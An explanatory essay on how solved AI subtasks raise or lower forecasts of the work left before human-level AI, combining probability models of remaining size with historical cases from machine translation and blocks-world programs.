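# How solved subtasks change estimates of the work left before human-level AI

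## How can solving part of an AI problem make the rest look larger?

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human ability depend on how much work people think is left, and people revise that estimate whenever an AI system does something new. A success can remove one or more obstacles. It can also reveal obstacles that nobody had listed, so that the goal looks further off than before. People can interpret the same results in opposite ways. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates.

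Software repair offers a small example. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects, and an AI system gets credit for a report if its fix passes a set of automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of these projects review 296 AI-written fixes to see whether they would accept them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they also rejected fixes by human programmers. METR does not consider this a hard limit on the systems, which had one attempt and no feedback, and it expects that better instructions would correct many of the faults. Still, anyone who had equated passing the tests with doing the job would now see more work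 left, because the fixes must also be acceptable to maintainers.

### What grows and what stays the same

In that example, the target is the work of a software developer. A target is the full capability whose arrival someone wants to forecast. Bigger targets include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive work, and the "automated coder" of the forecasting group AI Futures, which could take over the coding work of a leading AI company. Passing the tests is a subtask, a part of the target that developers can solve and test separately. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. The remaining size is how much developers must still solve to reach the target, whether counted in parts or measured on a scale.

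A sufficiency claim is a prediction that solving a particular subtask will be enough, or nearly enough, to reach the target. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) admits he believed some of these claims. He lists general understanding, reasoning and few-shot learning (picking up a task from a handful of examples) as abilities that people thought would be sufficient and that AI systems later acquired. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work.

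When solving part of an AI problem makes the rest look larger, people tend to confuse the true size of the problem, their estimate of that size, and the definition of the target. Suppose a target needs twelve parts, and a forecaster has listed five. Developers solve one of the five and discover four that were missing from the list. The true number of remaining parts has fallen from twelve to eleven, while the estimate has risen from five to eight. If the forecaster had instead decided that AGI must also be able to drive a car, the count would also have risen, but only because the target had changed, not because anyone had discovered more about the original one.

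Competing definitions make the last mix-up easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares three well-known ways of defining AGI: by level of performance, by a battery of psychological tests, and by how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argues that these are three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one. Sarma and colleagues find, however, that people still disagree substantially about dates when the definition is held constant. Patel changes the question when he concludes that his old definition of AGI was too narrow, and that change is disputed. But he also discovered something about the world, because his prediction about knowledge work failed regardless of how AGI is defined.

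### Five ways a success can raise the estimate

Later failures stay hidden until somebody fixes the earlier ones. If an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps, goes wrong at step three, nobody learns how it would have handled step seven had the earlier steps gone right. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the original fault and found it, at the median, 18% of the way through. An AI model did the tracing, so the exact figure is uncertain. Most of such a run is therefore poor evidence of how well the agent can handle the later steps. In METR's study, the share of acceptable fixes barely rose between the models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many fixes moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. For its main analysis, METR counted maintainers' reviews only of fixes that had passed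 the tests, so complaints about quality could not show up in those results until a fix passed.

Developers also tend to solve the easiest parts first, since they know how to start on those. Suppose ten parts need 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 8 and 12 years of work. Once developers finish the five one-year parts, they have completed half the parts but only 5 of the 36 years of work. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, thinks that AI research as a whole has followed this pattern. He argues that every problem on which AI succeeded was well-structured, with a fixed set of moves and a clear test for a right answer, whereas a problem like climate change has neither. This is probably too strong for systems that now work from loosely worded requests. Roitblat would answer that people have already supplied the structure through the training data, the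 choice of training task and the wording of the prompt.

Sometimes the method that solves a subtask does not work on the rest of the problem. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence, but the programs that won did it by searching a tree of moves and counter-moves. Anyone who had expected a winning program to reason about law or medicine as well had to add those tasks back to their estimate of the remaining work. As Roitblat points out, they could not have determined from the success alone whether the program had that broader ability, because a narrow method and a broad ability can produce the same score.

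Joining the parts takes work of its own, so an agent that can fix each of three bugs in isolation may still fail to fix all three in sequence. In *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair several bugs one after another in the same code, 48% of the failures on the second and third bugs came from what earlier repairs had left behind rather than the bug at hand. The share rose from 43% at the second bug to 52% at the third.

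People may also have described the target wrongly. Patel recounts a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. He may well have been right about that task. Patel objects that her job consists of a stream of such small judgements, many of them peculiar to one laboratory, and that building a separate training process for each would never be worthwhile. The job requires the ability to learn them as they come up, which the description "classify images" leaves out. Her job hasn't changed, so including this ability improves the estimate of a fixed target rather than redefining it.

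### When the parts multiply

A list of parts invites addition: nine solved out of ten looks like 90%. But many targets succeed as a whole only if every part does, and then the parts multiply. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another, succeed together with probability

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or about 35% of the time. Raise every step to 99% and the figure is 90%. Stretch the task to a hundred steps, still at 99% each, and it drops back to 37%. A system can look nearly finished when people test it part by part and still fail most of the time on the whole.

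The philosopher Toby Ord applied this to AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this assumption, the horizon at 99% reliability is about a seventieth of the horizon at 50%. The assumption fits METR's data on AI agents roughly as well as METR's own curve does, but Ord calls this only suggestive because the data cover one set of research-engineering tasks. Human success rates in the same data fell more slowly as tasks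 got longer, possibly because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs and found that a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. For a given average error rate, this means that errors are concentrated in fewer runs. If steps are right 90% of the time on average, each depends only on the one before, and the ratio is 11, then ten in a row come out right about 57% of the time, compared with 35% if they were independent. Agents also went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, which raises the chance of success further. Problems with joining the parts lower it, and testing each step alone doesn't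 reveal them. The simple product is therefore a baseline, and a real system can do better or worse.

Whether ability scores are added or multiplied can change an estimate of the distance to AGI more than a new model does. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits AGI into ten abilities drawn from a theory of human cognition, each worth a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports a score of 16% for the same profile using the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

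A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the 16% appears only because Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny floor value. With a floor of 1%, the same profile scores just under 40%. The point about weak parts still holds, but the exact percentage is close to arbitrary. Multiplying scores can also make progress look larger. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory score rises from zero to 30% while nothing else changes. Its ordinary average rises by three points, while its geometric mean, by the same formula, rises from 16% to about 55%.

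### When one method solves many parts

The estimate can also be too high, because one general method may solve many parts at once. Suppose developers have just solved the fourth of twenty missing abilities. If the same method also solves twelve of the remaining sixteen, only four are left, and a forecaster who assumes the old rate of progress will predict a date that is far too late.

Benchmark scores largely fit this pattern. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so a single dimension dominates the data. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, which covers 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. For pairs from different categories, it is still 0.68. In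 *One Capability or Many?* (2026), one component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores. If these abilities were separate problems, solved separately and at different times, the correlations should be much weaker.

The ten-part profile by Hendrycks and colleagues shows a similar pattern over time. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, seven of the ten scores rose. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems went from zero to seven out of ten, hearing from zero to six and vision from zero to four. A forecaster who expected AI to improve at one ability at a time would have failed to predict most of these gains. The other three scores (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed) did not change.

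A list of failures can also overstate the work left, because one failure may cause others. Rahman and colleagues sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types and found that the most common, invalid actions, mostly resulted from earlier errors in reasoning and planning. Better planning would therefore remove many other entries from the list. Fixing an early fault may uncover later ones, as in METR's study, but it may also prevent them. Rahman and colleagues also trained one small model to locate mistakes, using only runs from coding and computer use, and then used it to pick the best of an agent's several attempts. The success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a computer-use benchmark, and from 50.1% to 53.2% in bioinformatics, a field absent from the model's training. The gain in bioinformatics was small, but it required no separate tool.

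The correlations don't show whether scores rise together because one method got better or because developers worked on everything at once. Patel leans towards the second explanation. He describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for teaching models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. If he is right, the high correlations partly reflect how widely developers spend their training budgets, and abilities that nobody pays to train will not improve automatically. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single capability number predicts benchmark scores well, but that one model can still lead another at coding and trail it elsewhere. All these figures cover only abilities that have benchmarks.

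Despite his scepticism, Patel also thinks few problems remain. He argues that if machines could learn from experience as humans do, robotics would be largely solved, and they would need no special training on spreadsheets or macrophages. On his view, the main problem left is human-level learning on the job, and it is a big one that may take another five to ten years. He disagrees with people who expect AGI sooner mainly about whether present methods will solve this problem, rather than about how many problems are left.

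### From remaining size to a date

The time left is roughly the amount of work remaining divided by the speed at which developers do it, and a single success can change the estimates of both. Suppose people learn from a success that the remaining work is 50% larger than they thought, and that developers are working twice as fast as they thought. The estimate of the remaining work rises, but the expected wait falls by 25%.

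By Ord's figures, an agent's time horizon has to grow about seventyfold, or six doublings, before it can do at 99% reliability what it now does at 50%. At the seven-month doubling time that METR had found by early 2025, that would take three and a half years. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's measurement for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, was above that trend. If the doubling time were four months, the six doublings would take two years, so the estimated date would be eighteen months earlier even though the amount of work left was the same.

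## When should a solved subtask lengthen a forecast, and when should it shorten it?

Setting speed aside, suppose that a target needs 3, 4, 5 or 6 parts, each equally likely. Its expected size is 4.5 parts, so once developers have solved two, the expected remainder is 2.5. If they then solve a third and the target still hasn't arrived, it must need 4, 5 or 6 parts, which average 5. The estimated total has risen by half a part, but because three parts are now done, the expected remainder has fallen from 2.5 to 2.

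News that a target hasn't arrived can only rule out small sizes, so it never lowers the estimated total. The remainder can go either way, because one part comes off the list while the forecaster also loses the hope that this part was the last. Let R be the number of parts she expected to be left before the success, and q the probability she gave to this part completing the target, which is the strength of her sufficiency claim. On average, R − 1 parts should be left afterwards. That average includes a chance q that nothing is left, so if the target hasn't arrived, the expected remainder must be

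(R − 1) / (1 − q)

In the example, this is 1.5 / 0.75 = 2. The remainder grows exactly when q × R is greater than 1.

Two people in the 1970s might both expect AGI to need ten more parts, with winning at chess as the next one. One gives chess a 50% chance of being sufficient for AGI and thinks that otherwise AGI needs nineteen parts, counting chess. When a program wins and AGI doesn't follow, she has eighteen parts left, so her estimate has nearly doubled. The other gives chess only a 5% chance of being sufficient, and his estimate drops from ten parts to about 9.5. For a given starting estimate, the more confident someone was that a subtask would be sufficient, the higher their estimate of the remaining work when it isn't. People usually learn other things from a success, such as whether the method works elsewhere, and those can also move the estimate in either direction.

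### Three beliefs about the size of the target

To follow the remainder through a long series of successes, let S be the unknown total size and s the amount solved so far. The mean residual size is

m(s) = E[S − s | S > s]

or the expected amount left, given that the target needs more than the s already done. Engineers use the same quantity for machine components. *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate* defines it there as the expected additional lifetime of a component that has survived until a given time. Whether m rises or falls as s grows depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities that the forecaster gave to each size at the outset.

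Suppose that every size up to some ceiling L is equally likely (a uniform prior). If S is above s, it is equally likely to lie anywhere between s and L, and on average it lies halfway. So

m(s) = (L − s) / 2

and each unit of work takes half a unit off the remainder, as in the example with 3 to 6 parts.

With an exponential prior, the chance that the target needs more than s is e^(−s/θ), where θ is the average size. Given that s was not enough, the chance of needing more than x further units is

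e^(−(s + x)/θ) / e^(−s/θ) = e^(−x/θ)

Because s cancels out, the remainder has the same distribution as at the start, and m(s) equals θ for every s. Statisticians call such a distribution memoryless. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the example of a radioactive particle, whose expected remaining life does not depend on its age.

A Pareto prior is heavy-tailed, which means that very large sizes remain fairly likely. The chance that the target needs more than s is (k/s)^α, where k is the smallest possible size and the index α sets how quickly the odds fall. If S is above s, the chance that it also exceeds some larger x is (s/x)^α. This is the original formula with s in place of k. When α is above 1, the expected total is then αs/(α − 1), as Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, works out for the lifetimes of technologies. Taking away the s already done leaves

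m(s) = s / (α − 1)

which grows with every success. With an index of 2, the expected work left always equals the work done. With an index of 1 or less the mean is infinite, and forecasters have to use the median instead.

The table shows the expected remainder for three people who agree, once ten units of work are done, that ten are left.

| Work done | Uniform, up to 30 | Exponential, mean 10 | Pareto, index 2 |
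|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |

All three people raise their estimate of the total with each row. By the last row, their estimates of what is left differ tenfold.

The uniform prior suits someone who thinks that AGI needs a limited set of abilities, perhaps no more than a psychologist could list for humans. On that view, a long run of successes must bring AGI closer. The assumed limit is the weak point, because one ability on the list may turn out to be many once developers start working on it.

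Someone with an exponential prior believes that past successes are no guide to how many more subtasks AGI needs. She can answer "about ten more" after every success for decades without contradicting herself, though to others this looks like a refusal to learn. Her prior requires her to be sure of the chance that any given subtask will be the last, and hardly anyone has grounds to be sure of that.

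The Pareto prior fits a person who doesn't know the scale of the problem and can't say whether AGI takes ten parts or ten thousand. If ten were not enough, that is some reason to think that the scale is larger. I find this the most natural reading of ignorance, but

 it fits less well once somebody has data on the parts themselves, such as how often new ones still turn up.

### When a forecaster can foresee the growth

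Return to the forecaster who expects 4.5 parts, just before developers solve the third. There is a 25% chance that she will learn that the total is 3, and a 75% chance that she will raise her estimate to 5. The average of the two is

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.5

which is the estimate she already has. Nobody can coherently expect their own estimate of the total to rise on average. If she thought that the average would be 5.5, then 5.5 would be her real estimate, and she should give that number now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, calls the general rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: the probabilities that someone might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average out to the probability they hold beforehand. A likely small change in one direction has to balance an unlikely large change in the other. Here, a likely rise of 0.5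 balances a less likely fall of 1.5.

The rule applies only to the average revision, so a forecaster can reasonably expect her next revision to go in a particular direction. People often take the rule to forbid this, and Yudkowsky himself has treated slow revision in a predictable direction as a sign of poor reasoning. Lewis (2023) disagrees in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. His example is a forecaster who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning the 2022 French presidential election. She expects most of the news to favour Macron, because she thinks he will probably win. Favourable news might move her to 63% and unfavourable news to 54%, and if favourable news is twice as likely, the average is still 60%. In the same way, the forecaster with 4.5 parts can be 75% sure that her next revision will be upwards and still have no reason to make it early.

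Whether an estimate is likely to rise or fall also depends on the kind of news. A Pareto prior of index 2 puts three quarters of the probability below the mean, so if researchers could discover the true size directly, the estimate would fall three times out of four and occasionally jump far upwards. If they learn only whether the target has arrived yet, the estimate rises slightly each time it hasn't and falls sharply on the rare occasion that it has.

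Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. The same limit applies to the estimated size of a target, since a size can't be negative. For example, someone who thinks it 60% likely that she will later expect a target to have twenty parts should already expect at least twelve, so an estimate of ten would be inconsistent.

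### Why unsolved targets have a history of growth

Suppose a hundred targets each need 3 to 6 parts, with 25 targets of each size. Developers reach 25 targets after solving the third part, 25 after the fourth and 25 after the fifth. For the 25 targets still open, forecasters first expected 4.5 parts, then raised their estimate to 5, 5.5 and 6 as each of those parts proved not to be the last. Their original estimate was still unbiased, because the hundred targets needed 4.5 parts on average.

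AGI has not been reached yet, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would have a history of upward revisions. Lengthening the forecast further because "the estimate always grows" would count the same evidence twice, unless the estimate grew more than the original prior implied. Someone who looked only at targets that developers reached at the third part would make the opposite mistake and shorten the forecast too much, because in those cases the estimate fell from 4.5 to 3.

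Selection doesn't excuse every forecaster, because it accounts only for growth that the prior allowed. A person who said "six at most" and now faces a seventh part was wrong, and so was anyone who was certain of a sufficiency claim that failed. Patel describes such an error when he says he would have been certain about Gemini 3 and knowledge work. To find out whether forecasters as a group underestimate such problems, researchers need a reference class, a set of similar past cases, that includes the targets people reached early. Lewis would similarly judge individual forecasters by whether, over many questions, the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

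### Adding speed

Suppose now that eight parts are left and each takes two years, one after another, so that the target is due in year 16.

Suppose a forecaster expects the eight remaining parts to take two years each, which puts the target in year 16. The next part takes only one year, but the work on it reveals four parts that nobody had listed, so eleven remain. If she concludes that these will also take a year each, the target is now due in year 12, four years sooner than before. If the part instead takes two years, as she expected, and reveals three new ones, ten parts remain at two years each, and the target is delayed from year 16 to year 22.

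The quick solution brings the forecast date nearer only if enough of the extra speed carries over to the remaining parts. One year of the original 16 has passed and eleven parts are left, so those parts must average less than 15/11 years each, or about 1.36. If the forecaster lowers her estimate only from two years per part to one and a half, the target is due after 17.5 years, which is later than the original date.

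A quick solution to one subtask should shorten the forecast for the others only if the ease of one is evidence about the ease of the rest. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes a model in which AGI requires developers to achieve several independent goals, so that the ease of goals B and C is no reason to expect D to be easy. Davidson calls the independence assumption fairly unrealistic, but he thinks it need hold only roughly, for two of the goals, to justify modelling them separately. Even if the goals are related, developers' early speed may overstate how fast they will achieve the rest, because they tend to start with the easy parts.

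Uncertainty about speed lengthens the expected wait too. Suppose ten parts are left, and developers are equally likely to solve one a year or one every four years. The wait is then either 10 or 40 years, which averages 25, whereas dividing ten by the average speed gives only 16.

The expected wait can stay the same even as the estimate of remaining work grows. With a Pareto prior of index 2, there is always a one in four chance that the target needs more than twice the work already done. If developers double the total work done every three years, as forecasts based on exponential progress might assume, then each three-year period has a 75% chance of reaching the target, no matter how many have already passed.

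### When the only evidence is elapsed time

Some forecasters ignore subtasks and reason from the number of years that have passed without AGI. They use the same mathematics, with years in place of subtasks.

The oldest version is Laplace's rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures in a row, high values look less plausible, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is

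1 / (n + 2)

Davidson applies this to AGI, which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counts each year from 1956, when the field began, as a trial. After 64 failed trials by 2020, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%.

His main objection is that, with n = 0, the formula gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten years, which nobody should have believed about such an ambitious project. The figures also depend on the arbitrary length of a trial. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years becomes 99%.

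The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to go on lasting longer. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians' careers. For AGI, the thing that lasts is its absence. Ord shows that the effect can arise even if the yearly chance of an ending never changes, provided that nobody knows what that chance is. Suppose that it could be any rate k between 0 and some maximum K, all equally likely. For a known k, the chance of lasting beyond time t is e^(−kt). Averaged over all the possible rates, it is

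(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

which is close to 1/(Kt) once t is large. Doubling the time then halves the chance of survival, so the median time left equals the time already past. This is the Pareto case with an index of 1, and it grew out of exponential distributions with an unknown rate. Nothing about the problem itself has to get harder. Each year without an ending is evidence that the rate was low all along.

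The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same median by assuming that an observer arrives at a random moment in a thing's lifetime. In 1969 he used this assumption to predict that the Berlin Wall would last between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. The same reasoning, applied seventy years after 1956, gives a median wait for AGI of seventy more years, with a 95% range from less than two years to 2,730.

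The range is that wide because the method uses so little information. Ord stresses that Gott's argument depends on knowing nothing else. Guessing that people will live as long again as they already have is too high as often as it is too low, but it is a terrible way to predict when a 90-year-old will die. The effect also fades if the rate has a minimum above zero, and it disappears if the rate rises exponentially. Someone who thinks the chance of AGI grows in step with rapidly growing computing power therefore has little reason to expect the effect.

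Davidson's own method, which he calls semi-informative priors, keeps Laplace's approach but replaces the 50% starting chance. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then after n failures it is

1 / (N + n)

with his preferred setting for how quickly failures should count. He chooses N by looking at reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. His central value for N is 300. By 2020, 64 failures had lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Anyone who expected a hard problem from the start should learn little from a few decades of failure.

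Davidson also counts trials by research effort or computing power instead of years. Using computing power raised his central estimate from 4% to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow fast. Combining the versions, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the method, objects that AGI research has no clear "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the trials are dispensable because only the resulting spread of probability over the total time or effort AGI needs is important, and that his choice of inputs mostly determines this spread.

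Davidson himself raises the more serious objection, which is that the method leaves out all evidence about how close AGI is, so a solved subtask doesn't change its estimate. Even when he divides AGI into separate goals, he assumes only that at least one is unfinished. If the chance of success in the first hundred years is held fixed, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one goal, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The number of goals matters so little because the model allows for the possibility that only one is left. Davidson notes that knowing several independent goals were still unfinished might lower the probability instead.

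## Which AI problems grew as parts of them were solved?

Davidson's reference classes record how long ambitious projects took, but not how people's estimates changed during the work. Machine translation, programs for simplified worlds and self-driving cars have long enough histories, with dated forecasts, to follow those changes. In each case, after early successes, people expected the rest to follow fairly soon, but the next stage of work revealed problems they hadn't counted.

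### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a small system with six rules and a dictionary of 250 words, stems and endings. The demonstration used a little over sixty sentences, most of them about organic chemistry.

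The rules relied on code numbers the linguists had attached to the dictionary entries. For instance, the dictionary gave two translations for the Russian stem "ugl-", "angle" and "coal". The stem's code made the program check the next entry and print "angle" if it was the ending "-a" or "coal" if it was "-ya". Other rules swapped two neighbouring words or left a word out. No entry had more than two translations, and the sentences included no negatives or questions.

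Newspapers quoted Georgetown's Léon Dostert, who had started the project, as saying that machine translation might be a fact in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years". He expected 20,000 words to need about a hundred rules, and in *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (Chemical and Engineering News, 1954) he gave a hundred as the upper figure for scientific and technical literature. That meant eighty times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about seventeen times as many rules. A writer in a computing journal that year compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight and warned that a vast amount of work remained.

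After funding arrived in 1956, the Georgetown group studied the coding of the 1954 system for a few months and abandoned it. By January 1957, four teams at Georgetown were trying four different methods. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person to work more than half-time on machine translation, toured the main American groups in 1958. He concluded in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and that the "few" left were very hard.

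His main example, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), is "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy who finds his lost toy box. He supposes that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where children play. A reader picks the enclosure at once, because a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. The ending of the next word can't settle this, as it did for "ugl-", and he argued that no amount of surrounding text can either. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start the field, had suggested that a word's meaning becomes clear from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who use their knowledge of the world.

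His colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine that knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopaedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", and that even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

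Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers thought they were nearly done. Combining every possible meaning of each word in a twenty-word Russian sentence might give tens of thousands of English versions. If a program starts with 40,000 versions, settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3^4 = 81 versions remain, so it has eliminated 99.8% of them. But it has settled only 80% of the words, and if the work consists of yes-or-no choices, about 41% of it remains (log 81 / log 40,000). Bar-Hillel thought that in practice five or six words were left unsettled, and that these would take many times the effort of all the others. He borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the belief that the last fifth of a job takes a fifth of the work.

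According to figures in Dreyfus (1965), *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, American agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. The sponsors then set up a committee, ALPAC, to judge the results. In 1966 it reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, with no immediate prospect of a useful system. Most American funding ended. The committee also complained about how much editing the output needed, and pointed out that the 1954 translations had needed none, unlike those from later Georgetown systems. Hutchins considers this comparison invalid, because the linguists had written the 1954 rules for the sentences in the demonstration. The later systems looked worse because they had to translate text that nobody had chosen for them.

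Good general translation came about sixty years after Dostert's forecast of three to five years, but machine translation was put to narrower uses sooner. The US Air Force was using a descendant of the Georgetown work for rough translations of Russian by 1970, and a Canadian system began translating public weather forecasts in 1977. Good translation of ordinary text required different methods. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM stopped writing grammar rules and had a program estimate the most likely translation from a large collection of Canadian parliamentary debates, which exist in both English and French. Google's translation service used similar statistical methods from 2006, and in 2016 it began replacing them with neural networks, which learn the whole mapping from example translations. Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news. Other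 researchers found that this held when judges saw single sentences, but that judges preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents. Large language models now routinely handle "the box was in the pen".

Bar-Hillel came close to identifying the missing part. He wrote that only machines able to learn, in a sophisticated sense, would ever consistently produce high-quality translations. But he also warned his colleagues against overrating statistics, and in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) he called speculation about learning machines for translation premature at best. The learning systems got their knowledge of boxes and pens from text, so nobody had to write the encyclopaedia. Weaver's suggestion to look at more surrounding words also proved useful, once programs had learned from enough text to make sense of those words.

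Translation shows two of the mechanisms from the start of this account. Researchers solved the easy problems first, and the 1954 method didn't work on the rest. They would have misjudged the remaining work even if they had correctly counted the words left to add, because adding words to a table of codes could not produce the knowledge that the hard sentences required.

### Programs for simplified worlds

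One way to reduce the encyclopaedic knowledge a machine needs is to give it a very small world. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did this around 1970 with a program called SHRDLU. Its world was a simulated table holding coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could type an order in English, and the program would work out which object the user meant, clear away anything on top of it, move it, and later explain why it had done so.

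SHRDLU could even settle some ambiguities by using facts about its world, as Bar-Hillel had said translation required. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can refer to a pyramid that is already on a block, or to a block that is already in the box. The program checked which of these existed on the table. It could do this because Winograd had given it every fact about the table and every action anyone could take there.

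Researchers at MIT hoped to build up from small worlds to larger ones, and SHRDLU appeared amid bold forecasts based on a decade of successes. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, recounts that the AI researcher Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that by 1985 computers would do any task a human could. Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted in 1967 that researchers would achieve all of AI's important goals within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

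The small worlds proved hard to enlarge. Winograd gave an example of what lay outside his blocks world. If councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, a reader takes "they" to mean the councillors, but if the verb is "advocated" instead of "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Knowing about blocks doesn't help a program work out which group is meant. A program for council meetings would have needed its own facts, and one for hospitals or kitchens would have needed different ones. Winograd later gave up on the approach and became one of its critics.

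Adding facts also makes the relevant ones harder to find. In 1958, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the "advice taker", a program that would reason about everyday situations from facts written in logic. Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, asked how such a machine would pick the few relevant facts from the millions in its memory. This question hardly arises on SHRDLU's table, where almost every fact is relevant. The difficulty of giving machines everyday knowledge and getting them to use it sensibly came to be called the common-sense problem.

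In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to record common sense by hand. Two years later, he estimated that it would take about 250,000 rules. By 2017, the project had entered some 24 million rules and facts, roughly a hundred times as many statements as he had estimated, and its staff were still adding more.

MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, an application for defence research money, explains that on harder and more practical problems, the researchers also could no longer cleanly separate vision, planning, learning and search. For example, a low-level vision program might follow a line until it gradually faded. The fading would suggest that the line was a reflection on a smooth, shiny surface. That might identify the object, which might change the robot's whole plan. Even with a good program for each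 part, researchers would still have had to make the programs exchange this sort of information at every level.

In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and blamed much of its disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for a plan must consider every choice at each step, so the number of possible plans multiplies with each added step. With five options per step, a ten-step plan has 5^10, or about ten million, possible sequences. A twenty-step plan has about 95 trillion, and a computer examining a million per second would need three years to get through them. A method that works on a tabletop with a few blocks can therefore be useless in a room, even though the room poses the same kind of problem. British funding for AI fell sharply after the report.

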